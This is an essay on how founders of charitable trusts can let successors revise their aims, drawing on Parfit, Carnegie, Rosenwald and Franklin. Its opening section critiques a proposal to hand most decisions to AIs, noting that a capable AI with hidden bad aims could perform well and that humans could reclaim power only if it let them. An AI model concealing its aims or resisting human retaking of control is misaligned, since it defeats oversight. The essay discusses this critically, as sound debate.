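Some people would accept successors who don't keep the founder's aims, if they are wise enough. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The essay predicts that such systems could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and could decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

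Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to keep thinking about ethics and to change their values when they find good reasons. Quoting Williams on the wrongs of past societies, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs that merely kept today's values would probably preserve the wrongs of our own. This goes beyond a dispute about means because it would have humanity adopt new values on someone else's word, the kind of deference Howell finds most troubling.

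The essay sets demanding conditions for handing over most decisions to AIs. People should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. The AIs should be vastly more intelligent than people and very good at philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers. Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, a condition that Bentham's Bulldog says current systems don't meet. They should also be unwilling to fix their current values permanently. Before the handover, they should do well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company, and there should be a period when people make the important decisions with AI advice.

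If all these conditions held, much of the danger would be gone, but it is hard to know whether they hold. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved the problem of giving AIs the right aims or be dead. This may show that handing over could be right one day, but it doesn't help anyone decide when. A good record at running companies would show competence, but it would be weaker evidence of good aims, because an able system with bad aims would also have strong reason to run the companies well.

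One objection is that people would lose their say in how they are governed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already let representatives decide for them, and that most future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings than it protects. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

Another objection is that the AIs' values might become alien to us. The reply is that human values will change greatly anyway unless someone locks them in, so it would be better for careful reflection to guide the change. But we can still reasonably prefer some changes to others, just as the merchant can prefer some alterations to her hospital while knowing that later boards will alter it somehow.

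To prevent a company or government from building an AI that serves only its own interests, the essay suggests acting only when AIs from several rival developers agree. This offers some protection against one developer's ambitions, but less against errors the AIs share, since systems trained in similar ways could agree because of that training, as a board of nine doctors does.

Bentham's Bulldog also denies that handing power to AIs is clearly riskier than leaving it with humans, since humans can make harmful institutions permanent too. If the handover comes early, the essay recommends a legal process for taking power back. But humans can take power back from far more capable successors only if those successors let them, whereas humans who keep power can still hand it over later.

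The essay rejects a permanent human veto, arguing that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen wouldn't play better if an amateur could veto his moves. That is true, but nobody doubts that Carlsen is trying to win. The merchant's trustees were better than she was at choosing a source of water, but she still did better by stopping them when they were overconfident and a mistake could have poisoned the town. If people used a veto only on decisions that could do such serious harm, they would lose much less of the benefit of their successors' skill than if they used it on every decision.

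## What the founder's own values settle

A board that wants less illness in the town can disagree with the merchant about wells and still share her aim. But over a century, people's values can change as well as their medicine. Suppose that in 1810 she has settled townspeople in mind and believes that vagrants bring their fevers on themselves. By 1910 her trustees think a vagrant's fever matters as much as an alderman's, and they want to spend much of the fund on the lodging houses by the canal. Or suppose they have been reading the eugenicists, whom many educated people of the time admired, and want to help only the families they consider fit. Either board would be changing her aim. Most of us would want her to allow the first change and prevent the second, but writing "change your values only for better ones" in the deed would be useless, because both boards would think they had complied.

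### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. His foresight is unusual, since Quoidbach and colleagues found that people underestimate how much their values will change. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man asking as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from her promise.

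Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly believe that she is still bound by her promise, but explaining why is harder than it looks. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the request by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. The middle-aged Russian, however, is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever their terms. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. So the wife is still bound only if the man trying to release her is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

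Parfit's theory of personal identity provides such a sense. He holds that a person's survival over time consists largely of links of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When these links are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to her husband's earlier self, the young man she married, so nobody can now release her from it, just as nobody could if he had died.

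The case supports loyalty to the person who received a promise, but it doesn't support his ideals. Suppose the heir had been a devout monarchist who was afraid of becoming a socialist. He ties the estate to his family, and his wife promises never to let him give it to the peasants. On Parfit's reasoning, if he later becomes a socialist, she is just as bound by her promise as the first wife. Anyone who sympathises with the first wife but not the second is probably thinking about who ought to have the land. In Parfit's first version of the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man spoke only of his "later self". The 1984 version added the word "corrupted", which assumes that the older man's reasons are bad.

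The Russian is at least trying to bind himself. Parfit points out that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but it is less clear that I can make a promise on behalf of my own later selves, because plausibly people can bind only themselves. He adds that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses this principle against the example. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck also notes that twenty years will have changed the wife, so her promise may have lapsed too, along with her marriage vow. If a change of self counts as a death, she was also widowed when her husband's politics changed.

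The merchant avoids Beck's objection about property, because she is giving away money she already has. But her position is weaker than the Russian's in other ways. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people have practical rather than metaphysical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time. A man who starts a long apprenticeship, for instance, has to count on his later self to finish it. That may entitle the Russian to some say over his later self's conduct, but the trustees of 1910 are other people on any theory of identity. The merchant's instructions could also leave a vagrant without a bed, whereas the Russian gives up his own comfort.

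The founder's trustees have made a promise, as the Russian's wife did, but their own values have changed, as the Russian's did. The founder is therefore relying on them to guard her wishes against their own change of mind.

### Telling growth from drift

When good reasons change what a person or institution cares about, the new values are better justified than the old ones, and the change is moral growth. Any other change in values is value drift.

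A founder can't list in advance the growth she would accept. As Parfit observes, someone who thinks she is always growing wiser, and can predict a change of mind, has in effect already changed her mind. If the merchant foresaw in 1810 that wiser people would care equally about vagrants, she would start doing so herself. If she expected her judgement to get worse, she would trust what she thinks now. Parfit mentions poets who make worse choices in each new edition of their *Selected Poems*. He sees no general reason to favour either expectation. So the merchant can allow only for growth she can't yet describe, and she needs some other way to recognise it.

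A successor's values can drift without getting worse. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less, because there are more things worth caring about than anyone has room for. In the same way, the hospital's board might lose interest in fever and work on blindness instead, while still thinking fever as bad as before. The town might be just as well off. But the merchant would have no reason to defer to such a board about what matters, because it changed its focus without learning anything.

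One possible mark of growth is that the change came from reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill helped to write, uses the example of polygamy among the Mormons. In 1890, under pressure from the United States government to end the practice, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may well be right, but their new opinion seems to have begun as a way of avoiding trouble, which casts doubt on whether the change was growth.

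The eugenicists had plenty of reasons, with pedigrees and statistics to support them. The reasons were bad, but a hospital trustee in 1910 might not have been able to tell. Growth can also happen without any argument. A trustee who spends a winter visiting the lodging houses may come to care about the people in them without hearing anything new. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) mentions people whose values change after they are diagnosed with a serious illness. The shock may have changed their values, or illness may have let them see society as outsiders do. Other people would find it hard to tell which had happened.

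Another possible mark is that the earlier self would accept the change on reflection. Pettigrew discusses a similar proposal, that people whose preferences are going to change should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. His example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She values her friends and voluntary work more than family life, and is glad she does. If she adopts, she will value the child more and be glad of that instead. Her preferences about her preferences would change too, so she can't use them to decide which preferences to trust.

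Naming the earlier self as judge settles the question, but only by letting whoever came first decide. The young Russian has already decided that losing his ideals would be corruption, and he may refuse to listen to the older man. It would be fairer to ask what he would think after hearing the older man's whole case with an open mind. But when the two are far apart, this has the same problem as asking what a fully informed merchant would approve. Forethought asks readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A priest who had learned enough to agree would no longer think much like a Sumerian priest.

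The merchant lived only a century before her trustees and shares most of their ideas. She could probably accept an argument that a vagrant's child had done nothing to deserve typhoid. Unfortunately, she might also accept the eugenicists' arguments, since she already thinks that some people bring illness on themselves.

Finally, one can ask whether interest or pressure explains the change. The middle-aged Russian's change is suspect because a man with vast estates has a large interest in believing that landlords should keep them. So is the change in Pettigrew's police recruit, who values independence, joins a force knowing that recruits nearly always take on the values around them, and becomes more conformist. In both cases, the change would probably have happened whether or not the new values were better.

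But interest and pressure can also improve people's values. Forethought's examples of pressure include Britain pushing other countries to abolish slavery, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Forethought also credits much of the progress against discrimination to its victims, who campaigned on their own behalf. As with the chairman whose brother owned the foundry, a suspect motive doesn't show that the successors are wrong.

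The eugenicist board might have all three marks. It has reasons, the merchant might come to agree with it, and none of its members stands to gain. Its reasons are bad, but she could find that out only by examining them. The marks are more useful for rejecting changes, such as the Russian's, than for approving them.

### What makes an aim worth keeping

How much room a founder should leave for new values also depends on what she thinks values are. If she believes in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, then asking whether a vagrant's illness matters as much as an alderman's is like asking whether typhoid travels in water, and her trustees may know the answer better than she did. She wants the fund to do what is really worth doing, so if she is mistaken about what that is, a board that obeyed her would defeat her purpose. Douglas's argument that what our descendants will do is some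 evidence of what is right applies most directly to a founder like this.

Yet people who believe in moral truth have often tried to make their view of it permanent, like the clergymen in Kant's example who swore to an unalterable creed. The belief favours leaving successors room only if the founder thinks she may be wrong and that they are more likely than she is to find out. Parfit asks why we should assume that we are more likely to be right now. He points out that the same doubt applies to other people's values. If the merchant has no grounds for trusting her own values over the board's, she has none for trusting them over those of anyone else who is equally likely to be right, including the vagrants. She ought then to give weight to all of their values, and her successors would have no special claim. Parfit doesn't fully accept this reasoning, and he also feels the force of the reply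 that it is absurd to tell people not to value more what they value more.

Successors might find a moral truth and still not act on it. Forethought's essay suggests that if there are such truths, most people would probably find them strange and unwelcome. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily makes a person more reluctant to do it. If so, people have a motive to avoid finding out, and a board could stay away from the lodging houses so as not to feel obliged to improve them. Other philosophers think the belief need not move anyone. In that case, the board could visit the houses, agree that they were a disgrace, and still leave them as they were.

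A founder may instead think that no values are true independently of people, and that what matters is what she would want after careful reflection. Her present wishes can still be wrong by her own standards. Perhaps the merchant cares about everyone who falls ill through no fault of their own, and leaves out the vagrants only because she has never thought about how they catch typhoid. A board that included them would then be doing what she would have wanted on reflection. She should let her successors make changes, but only those that her own reflection would have led to.

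Her trustees will reflect for themselves and may reach different conclusions. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. When they reflect, people also differ over how to resolve conflicts among their wishes, how far to trust intuition over a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their starting point. If the trustees faced ten independent choices of this kind, and had a 90 per cent chance of choosing as the merchant would on each, they would have only about a 35 per cent chance of agreeing with her on all ten. On this view of value, she should ask them to work out what she would have concluded, though they may well report their own conclusions instead.

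On the simplest view, what matters to a founder is what she wants now. If she prefers one outcome to another, it is better as far as she is concerned, and no later change of heart, even her own, can show that she was wrong. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* raises the question of how far people are justified in imposing stability on their present attitudes towards the future. A founder who holds the simplest view tries to impose stability on other people's attitudes as well.

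The founder still has good reason to let her trustees change the means, since trustees who replace the hospital with something that works better are giving her what she wants now. That reason doesn't extend to letting them change her aim. If she simply doesn't care about vagrants, the board that helps them and the board that studies pedigrees have both taken her money for their own purposes.

But a founder may also want other people to choose for themselves. Franklin seems to have wanted this for the money that remained after two hundred years. If the merchant cared about the town governing itself as well as about its health, she would get part of what she wanted even if the town voted for a concert hall. She would value the voters' choosing even if she didn't expect them to choose wisely, though probably not enough to accept any result.

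Some of the merchant's wishes may also depend on whether people go on sharing them. She might want her portrait in the entrance hall only for as long as people like having it there. Parfit's wish to be a poet was different, because he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. If the merchant went through her deed to see which wishes depend on others sharing them, she might find she had less to protect than she thought.

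A founder who can't decide which of the three views is right can still be fairly confident about means. All three would let her trustees lay the pipes if their judgment about pipes is more likely to be right than hers, but they disagree about the lodging houses.

### Fixing values for good

A merchant can hope to fix her values in one hospital for perhaps a century, but Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, writes about people who might fix theirs everywhere and permanently. He expects that a small group of AI developers will have to take drastic action to prevent a catastrophe, and argues that they must not use that power to decide what the future will be like. They should make the world safe, then leave that decision to some process that lets people's values mature. Lock-in is an arrangement that makes present values very hard for later people to change. To show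 what is wrong with it, Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. He thinks it would be just as tragic if a modern society did so. The handoff essay by Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar complaint about AIs that would merely keep today's values.

The example assumes that our morals are better than the Romans', and most people would agree. But Forethought shares the worry, which Price tried to answer, that every generation sees progress because it judges by its own standards. Forethought also suggests that liberal values may have spread for reasons unrelated to moral insight. They may have spread in a single wave that owed much to luck and might not have happened if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because industrial societies that hold them tend to prosper, which might no longer be true if machines did all the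 work. Or people may have conformed for the sake of peace and trade. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further progress.

The essay adds that some things have got worse, at least by certain standards. There were no factory farms in 1900, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals in them. Even if past progress was real, its causes may not work again. Chickens, for example, can't protest or go on strike as people who suffered discrimination could.

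MacAskill and his co-author also doubt that today's moral agreement will last. Nearly everyone values health, partly because it helps with almost anything else a person might want. The merchant, the eugenicists and the friends of the vagrants could all vote for clean water. Once the town had it, they would start to disagree about what else to do and for whom. MacAskill once estimated that the future, provided humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. He now estimates between 5 and 10 per cent, so he still expects people to miss most of what they could achieve. A founder who leaves everything open because she trusts later people to find what is good may be trusting them too much.

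This weakens Soares's argument, but it isn't a good reason for lock-in. If later people are unlikely to agree on what is good, it would be odd if the present generation, or one merchant, had already found it. Forethought says early lock-in could prevent a very good future even if people later came to want one.

The essay presents bargaining between people who still disagree as more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary civilisation, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a hospital board that disagreed about the vagrants could divide its beds. Such bargains also require that nobody has fixed the outcome in advance.

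Even if a founder refuses to lock in her values, other people may lock in theirs. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik explains why an agent would want to, quoting the AI researcher Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered the agent so that it enjoyed burning books, it would later destroy what it now wants to protect, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. Marriage vows, company bylaws and mission statements are weaker attempts to keep values from changing. The example is persuasive partly because the arsonist sabotages the agent rather than giving it a reason to burn books. If the agent had come to care more about readers than about bindings, and had started giving its books away, we might call that growth.

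Tomasik suspects that it is hard to preserve goals for long. The goals of a large organisation or society result from the actions of many people with different aims, so they aren't stored in any one place. They also have to survive every change of personnel. Suppose the hospital's board renews itself every five years, and the merchant's aim has a 95 per cent chance of passing on intact each time. If nobody ever restores the aim once it is lost, it has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Permanent instructions are therefore a poor choice for most founders, because they restrict successors most in the early years, when the founder's aim is fairly safe anyway, and are likely to have failed by the time her successors are strangers to her.

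Tomasik thinks values might still become fixed one day, after drifting for long enough. He suspects that by then they could be almost completely alien to us. He imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, that notices its relatives' tails getting longer and concludes that they will keep getting longer forever. He thinks people who expect humanity to go on becoming more compassionate may be making the same mistake. If Tomasik is right, Soares can't count on the future turning out well just because nobody has interfered with it.

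A commenter on Soares's essay agreed with him about lock-in but found one consequence very hard to accept. Keeping the future free also keeps torture possible, and abolishing suffering for good would mean deciding what the future is like. The commenter most dreaded the thought of a demon offering a button that would end suffering but also lock in the commenter's own opinions and tastes about how to live.

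A founder can sometimes separate what the button combines, by forbidding a few acts permanently and leaving everything else open. The merchant might forbid her trustees ever to experiment on patients against their will, but let them change the hospital's purpose, site and name. She would still be imposing her present values on them, but she can be much surer that cruelty is wrong than that she knows the best use of a hospital. Later people would also lose very little from the ban, unless they turned out to have a good reason for cruelty.

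Such a ban is harder to write for acts that the people doing them don't regard as cruel. If the deed had forbidden "needless suffering", the eugenicists could have decided what was needed. If it had forbidden any treatment that hurt a patient, they would have had fewer excuses, but the hospital couldn't have performed surgery in 1810, when surgeons had no anaesthetics.

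## Ways of leaving room for correction

A founder who trusts her successors about some things but not others has to write clauses that say which. Charities have tried several kinds of clause, and each guards against one kind of mistake but makes another more likely.

### A fixed aim and open methods

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Corporation of New York in 1911 for "the advancement and diffusion of knowledge and understanding", and meant it to last indefinitely. *Deed of Gift* (Carnegie, 1911), his letter assigning the trustees their first $25 million, gave them "full authority to change policy or causes hitherto aided" whenever they thought it necessary or desirable. *Men of Wealth*, a New Zealand newspaper article on Papers Past, quotes his reason, that "conditions upon the earth inevitably change". He added, "They shall best conform to my wishes by using their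 own judgment." Taken literally, this means that trustees who use their own judgment are following Carnegie's wishes, almost whatever they decide.

The trustees used this power while Carnegie was still alive. He had paid for 2,811 free public libraries, but some communities made little use of theirs. In the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Carnegie Corporation Turns 100*, Leslie Lenkowsky writes that the trustee Henry Pritchett commissioned a report from an economics professor, who recommended concentrating on efficient library service and not necessarily on new buildings. James Bertram, another trustee and Carnegie's right-hand man, was furious. The Corporation stopped paying for new libraries anyway in 1917, and soon began a scheme to train librarians. Lenkowsky finds the report's conclusion a little suspicious, because Pritchett also ran a separate Carnegie foundation for improving education.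 But the change probably served Carnegie's aim of spreading knowledge, since libraries that few people use do little to spread it.

This is harder to say of the Corporation's work in the 1970s. It paid for a study of inequality, published in 1972, whose principal author argued for "what other countries usually call socialism". Five years later, a council it sponsored blamed the American economic system for many of poor families' troubles. Lenkowsky argues that Carnegie had wanted philanthropy to preserve that system, limit the growth of government, and help only people who would help themselves. He thinks the trustees drifted because they relied on experts and picked up their politics. But he accepts that the Corporation kept to fields Carnegie cared about, such as education, science and peace.

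A study of inequality does advance knowledge, whatever its author recommends, so the trustees could say they had kept Carnegie's stated aim. Lenkowsky's complaint is about convictions that Carnegie published elsewhere but did not make a condition of the gift. Letting successors choose the methods protects a project from its founder's mistakes about means, but it also lets them discard anything the founder thought too obvious to put in the deed. This risk is greater when the aim is as broad as Carnegie's. The merchant's aim of reducing illness in the town rules out much more, and anyone can check progress towards it by counting the cases.

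### An end date

Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought that trustees became timid and bureaucratic when their money was permanent. *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, written by his grandson Peter Ascoli for the Philanthropy Roundtable, describes how in April 1928 he told the trustees of his own fund, which held about $20 million, to spend all of it within 25 years of his death. He also limited every trustee except himself and the fund's head to six consecutive years. In two magazine articles in 1929, he argued that nobody could predict what the United States would need in 500 years, and that tying up money for that long showed a lack of confidence in the future.

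One of his examples was Bryan Mullanphy, who left money to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. After the railways came, it took seven court cases over more than thirty years to change the trust's purpose, according to Heather Higgins, who argues for limiting foundations' lifespans in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* If Mullanphy had set an end date, the trust would have spent the money while there were still such travellers to help.

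An end date works even if nobody notices that a plan has become obsolete, and it leaves a disloyal board less time to misuse the fund. But it doesn't correct mistakes the founder makes at the start. If the merchant had died in 1810 under a rule like Rosenwald's, her trustees would have spent everything on fever wards by 1835, before anyone could have told them about the wells. Under Mill's rule, the State could still have redirected the money after the trial period.

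Rosenwald's fund closed in 1948, sixteen years after his death, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. It nearly closed sooner because all its assets were in Sears shares, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy says fell from $190 before the crash of October 1929 to $10 in June 1932.

The main objection is that some problems outlast any fixed term. People would still be falling ill in the merchant's town in 1835, and in 1910. Rosenwald answered that later generations would pay for their own needs, but the president of Harvard, A. Lawrence Lowell, wrote to him that he wasn't so sure they would be as generous. In a birthday message printed by the Jewish Daily Bulletin, Rosenwald accepted endowments for colleges and other institutions that needed steady support, provided the trustees could spend some of the capital. He suggested a limit of 5 or 10 per cent a year. If nothing else changed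 the capital, a board that took 5 per cent of what remained every year would have 28 per cent left after 25 years, and one that took 10 per cent would have 7 per cent.

When the Rockefeller family asked Congress to charter their foundation in 1910, supporters said it would always be useful because humanity would always need help. Edward Devine, who edited a weekly magazine about charity, asked whether humanity would always need the precise kind of help favoured by a small group of men who had chosen one another. A lasting problem justifies a lasting fund only if the people running the fund keep finding good remedies. According to *Should Foundations Live Forever?* (Wooster, 1998), the family accepted most of Devine's proposals, including a requirement to close after a hundred years. Congress still refused the charter, and the family obtained one from New York in 1913 with no time limit.

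Michael Joyce, who replies to Higgins in the same Philanthropy Roundtable volume, objects that most donors want their foundations to last, so limiting every foundation's life by law would defeat their intentions. He also points out that foundations can stray from the beginning. Harry John, for instance, lost control of his own foundation while he was alive, which no end date after his death could have prevented.

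### Whether expiry protects the founder's purpose

Francie Ostrower compared 70 foundations that planned to close with 650 that meant to last for ever, and interviewed 31 trustees and chief executives. She summarised the results in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans* (2009). Among foundations whose donor had died, 91 per cent of the limited-life ones said keeping to the donor's intent was a very important test of their effectiveness, compared with 65 per cent of the perpetual ones. The donor's interests were a very important criterion for choosing grants at 58 per cent of limited-life foundations and 37 per cent of perpetual ones.

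The gap is large, but officials were reporting what they considered important, which may not match where the money went. Donors who care most about control may also be the most likely to set an end date and to pick loyal trustees, so the end date may not be what keeps the trustees loyal. The questions also don't distinguish a donor's aim from the donor's methods, so a board that kept the fever wards and one that replaced them with pipes could both say that they took the merchant's intent very seriously.

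Some of Ostrower's other findings suggest that boards sometimes close a foundation out of loyalty to its donor. A few boards with no end date decided to close because they feared that trustees who had never known the donor would drift from the donor's values. A few boards with an end date considered moving the assets into a new, permanent foundation when it arrived, so an end date also depends on the cooperation of the trustees it is supposed to restrain. One donor, who had seen foundations make poor grants because they were running out of time, decided to spend much of her money while she was alive and leave the rest permanently to her family's judgement, accepting that they might not use it as she would.

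### Two hundred years of orders

Franklin took the opposite approach in his codicil, which specified exactly whom the managers in Boston and Philadelphia were to lend to for two centuries. His figure of £131,000 after a hundred years is £1,000 growing at 5 per cent a year, which assumes that all the money is always on loan and that every borrower repays with interest. Growth at 4 per cent would have produced only about £50,000. He calculated the final sum of £4,061,000 by multiplying the £31,000 left over from the first century by 131.

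Fewer tradesmen qualified for Franklin's loans as apprenticeship declined. He had allowed Boston to lend any surplus in neighbouring towns, but apprenticeship was dying out there too. Boston's managers put much of their money into an insurance company instead, and after the first century the city used part of the fund to start a trade school. For most of the last fifty years, Philadelphia lent its money mainly to house buyers.

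Franklin's forecast comes to about $18 million at the exchange rate that Appalachian State University's *Ben's Life and Will* uses for the first century. That is four times what Boston had in 1990. Franklin left each city 26 per cent of the final sum and its state the rest. Philadelphia's $520,000 may be only the city's share, and if so, the whole fund was worth about $2 million.

Strict orders protected the capital, because a freer board might have spent the thousand pounds on a bridge in 1800 and left nothing for anyone in 1990. But the orders also reserved the money for borrowers who no longer existed. Higgins notes that when the first payment came due, the cities had already completed the public works Franklin had in mind. This did no great harm, since the managers were free to choose others.

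Franklin suspected his plan might not survive. He wrote that he had perhaps "too much flattered" himself by supposing it would run without interruption, and he trusted that "expedients will be found" for unforeseen difficulties. In effect, he relied on managers to bend his rules but did not give them permission to do so. That works if the managers are sensible, but a manager who lends to house buyers because there are no apprentices breaks the same rule as one who lends to his cousins.

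### Wishes that trustees may refuse

A founder can avoid this by giving trustees wide legal powers and putting her preferences in a letter of wishes. Trustees must consider the letter but don't have to obey it, though in practice they usually do. She can also change it more easily than a will or a trust deed. The merchant could use the deed to require the trustees to reduce illness in the town, and write in her letter that she would like a fever hospital because her physicians tell her fevers come from foul air. A trustee who reads the letter in 1910 will see at once that her reason no longer holds.

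Simon Guggenheim did something similar when he set up his foundation in 1925. He wrote that he expected the trustees to keep the capital invested and hoped they would never reduce it. But Wooster shows that Guggenheim put no limit on their legal power to spend it in an emergency, and let them decide what counted as one.

A letter guards against an instruction that outlives its purpose, and trustees can set it aside without going to court. It offers little protection against trustees who don't care what the founder wanted, because they can consider her wishes briefly and then do as they like. Such letters are normally private, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees considered them at all. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley wanted her fortune to help dogs. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times* (2010), her trustees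 bowed to public pressure and gave most of the money to other causes, which the more general language of her trust arguably allowed. Many people would think this an improvement, but for most of the money the trustees changed her aim, not just the means of pursuing it.

Joyce thinks founders should write much more, leaving a full account of their views like *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that explained and defended the American Constitution. This would help a loyal board apply the founder's reasons to cases she never imagined, but it would also give a disloyal board more passages to quote out of context.

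### Rules for changing the rules

The merchant could instead order a fever hospital and say how her trustees may amend the order. The usual safeguard is a voting threshold, such as two-thirds of the board. Suppose each of nine trustees independently has a 70 per cent chance of voting for a good change and a 30 per cent chance of voting for a bad one.

| Votes needed out of nine | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a bad change passes |
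|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

Requiring six votes instead of five blocks three-quarters of the bad changes that would have passed, but also about a fifth of the good ones. If all nine trustees have to agree, almost nothing changes, and a founder who chose that rule would have to be very sure of her original plan. The figures depend on the trustees thinking independently, and no threshold will stop a bad change that appeals to nine like-minded doctors. The founder also has to protect the amendment clause, or five trustees could vote to lower the threshold to five.

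Someone outside the board can catch mistakes that its members share. The Rockefellers' revised charter would have let a group of public officials and university presidents veto new trustees. Carnegie did not object to outside oversight when a federal commission questioned him in 1915, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2003). A critic of Carnegie's Dunfermline trust, whose essay appears on Electric Scotland, wanted its trustees to be elected, but no more often than every five years, so that each board had time to develop its plans.

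An outsider may also block good changes, especially if it can consider only the founder's intentions. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, set up a trust with his wife to run an orphanage for poor white boys. The Chronicle article recounts that courts let the orphanage become a residential school open to girls and to children of any race. By 1999 the trust had $850 million in unspent reserves, and its trustees asked to spend $75 million on an institute to train teachers of needy children. Former pupils objected, and the court refused because it thought the institute was too far from Hershey's main aim.

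A founder may also write clauses that nobody can amend. Article V of the American Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and it still prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Such clauses guard against a later majority that would abandon something essential. But founders tend to entrench the clauses they had to fight hardest for, and these aren't always the ones most worth keeping. The merchant's trustees could still lay pipes if she entrenched her aim, but if she entrenched the hospital, they would need Parliament to override her, even if the wells were killing many people.

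### Why waiting and explaining help

A delay can separate considered changes from fashionable ones, because good reasons tend to last longer than enthusiasm. Suppose the merchant requires her trustees to vote twice, six years apart, before they can close the wards. If she also adopts Rosenwald's six-year limit for every trustee, no trustee's term will cover both votes, so the change has to persuade two different boards.

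If half the proposals that pass a first vote are sound, and six years later nine in ten of the sound ones but only three in ten of the others still have a majority, then three-quarters of the changes that pass both votes will be sound. But a second vote is weak protection against a fashion that lasts. Educated people admired eugenics for decades, so a second board would probably have approved of it as warmly as the first.

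Waiting also delays the benefits of sound changes. Suppose each sound change prevents 100 cases of fever a year, each unsound one causes 100, and the results matter for thirty years from the first vote. If half the proposals that pass a first vote are sound, the average proposal prevents no cases with a single vote. With two votes, it prevents 720, even though changes have only 24 years to take effect. But if nine-tenths are sound, the average proposal prevents 2,400 cases with a single vote and only 1,872 with two. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile only if fewer than about 73 per cent of the proposals that pass a first vote are sound. A founder who expects a careful board should therefore make it wait less, or not at all.

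The waiting is more useful if trustees have to give their reasons. Trustees who want pipes in 1910 would have to write down that typhoid is concentrated in a few streets, that those streets share bad wells, and that closing one well as a trial should reduce the cases there within a year or two. By 1916 the next board could see whether that happened. Trustees who want pipes because the next town has them would find it harder to make a prediction that a later board could check.

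When Vartan Gregorian became president of the Carnegie Corporation in 1997, he reviewed its programmes before changing them. *Some Preliminary Thoughts* (Gregorian, 1997) describes staff meetings that began in October, interviews with every trustee, and five seminars with outside experts, some of whom had never dealt with the Corporation. Gregorian asked what each programme was for and how well it was working, and he planned to publish new guidelines the following June. He said that he didn't believe in "change for change's sake", and he quoted a former trustee's view that foundations should have "glass pockets", meaning that the public should be able to see what they do with their money.

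Gregorian's review, like most, was run by people who would carry out its conclusions. People who already have a decision in mind can commission a review to justify it, as Bertram may have suspected when he read the report on libraries. A founder can make this harder by requiring the board to publish its reasons before the first vote and hear from at least one person who disagrees.

### The fever hospital under each device

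The merchant could have used any of these devices in 1810. The table covers the case in which she died that year and the board first became convinced about the wells in 1910.

| What the deed provides | When the fund could pay for pipes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fever hospital for ever, with no power to amend | Only if someone overrides the deed | Parliament, or possibly a court |
| Less illness, by any method | 1910 | The trustees |
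| Everything spent within 25 years | Never | The townspeople, who must find their own money |
| A hospital for a century, then public works | 1910 | The trustees |
| Less illness, with the hospital as a wish | 1910, once they have considered her letter | The trustees |
| A hospital, unless two votes six years apart change it | 1916 | Two successive boards |

Three of these give the same date, but they differ in whether the board could have acted sooner. If a trustee had mapped the typhoid cases in 1880, the board could have laid pipes thirty years earlier under an open deed or a letter of wishes. Under a plan like Franklin's, it would have had to wait until 1910, and even then it could have spent only about three-quarters of the money on public works, which might not have paid for a working water main.

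An open deed would also have let an earlier board make a worse choice. In 1832, trustees frightened by cholera might have sold the hospital to pay for burning tar in the streets, believing the smoke would purify the air. Franklin's plan would have stopped them. The two votes probably would have too, since the epidemic would have passed by 1838. The letter of wishes might have made them hesitate, but the merchant's remarks about foul air could equally have encouraged them.

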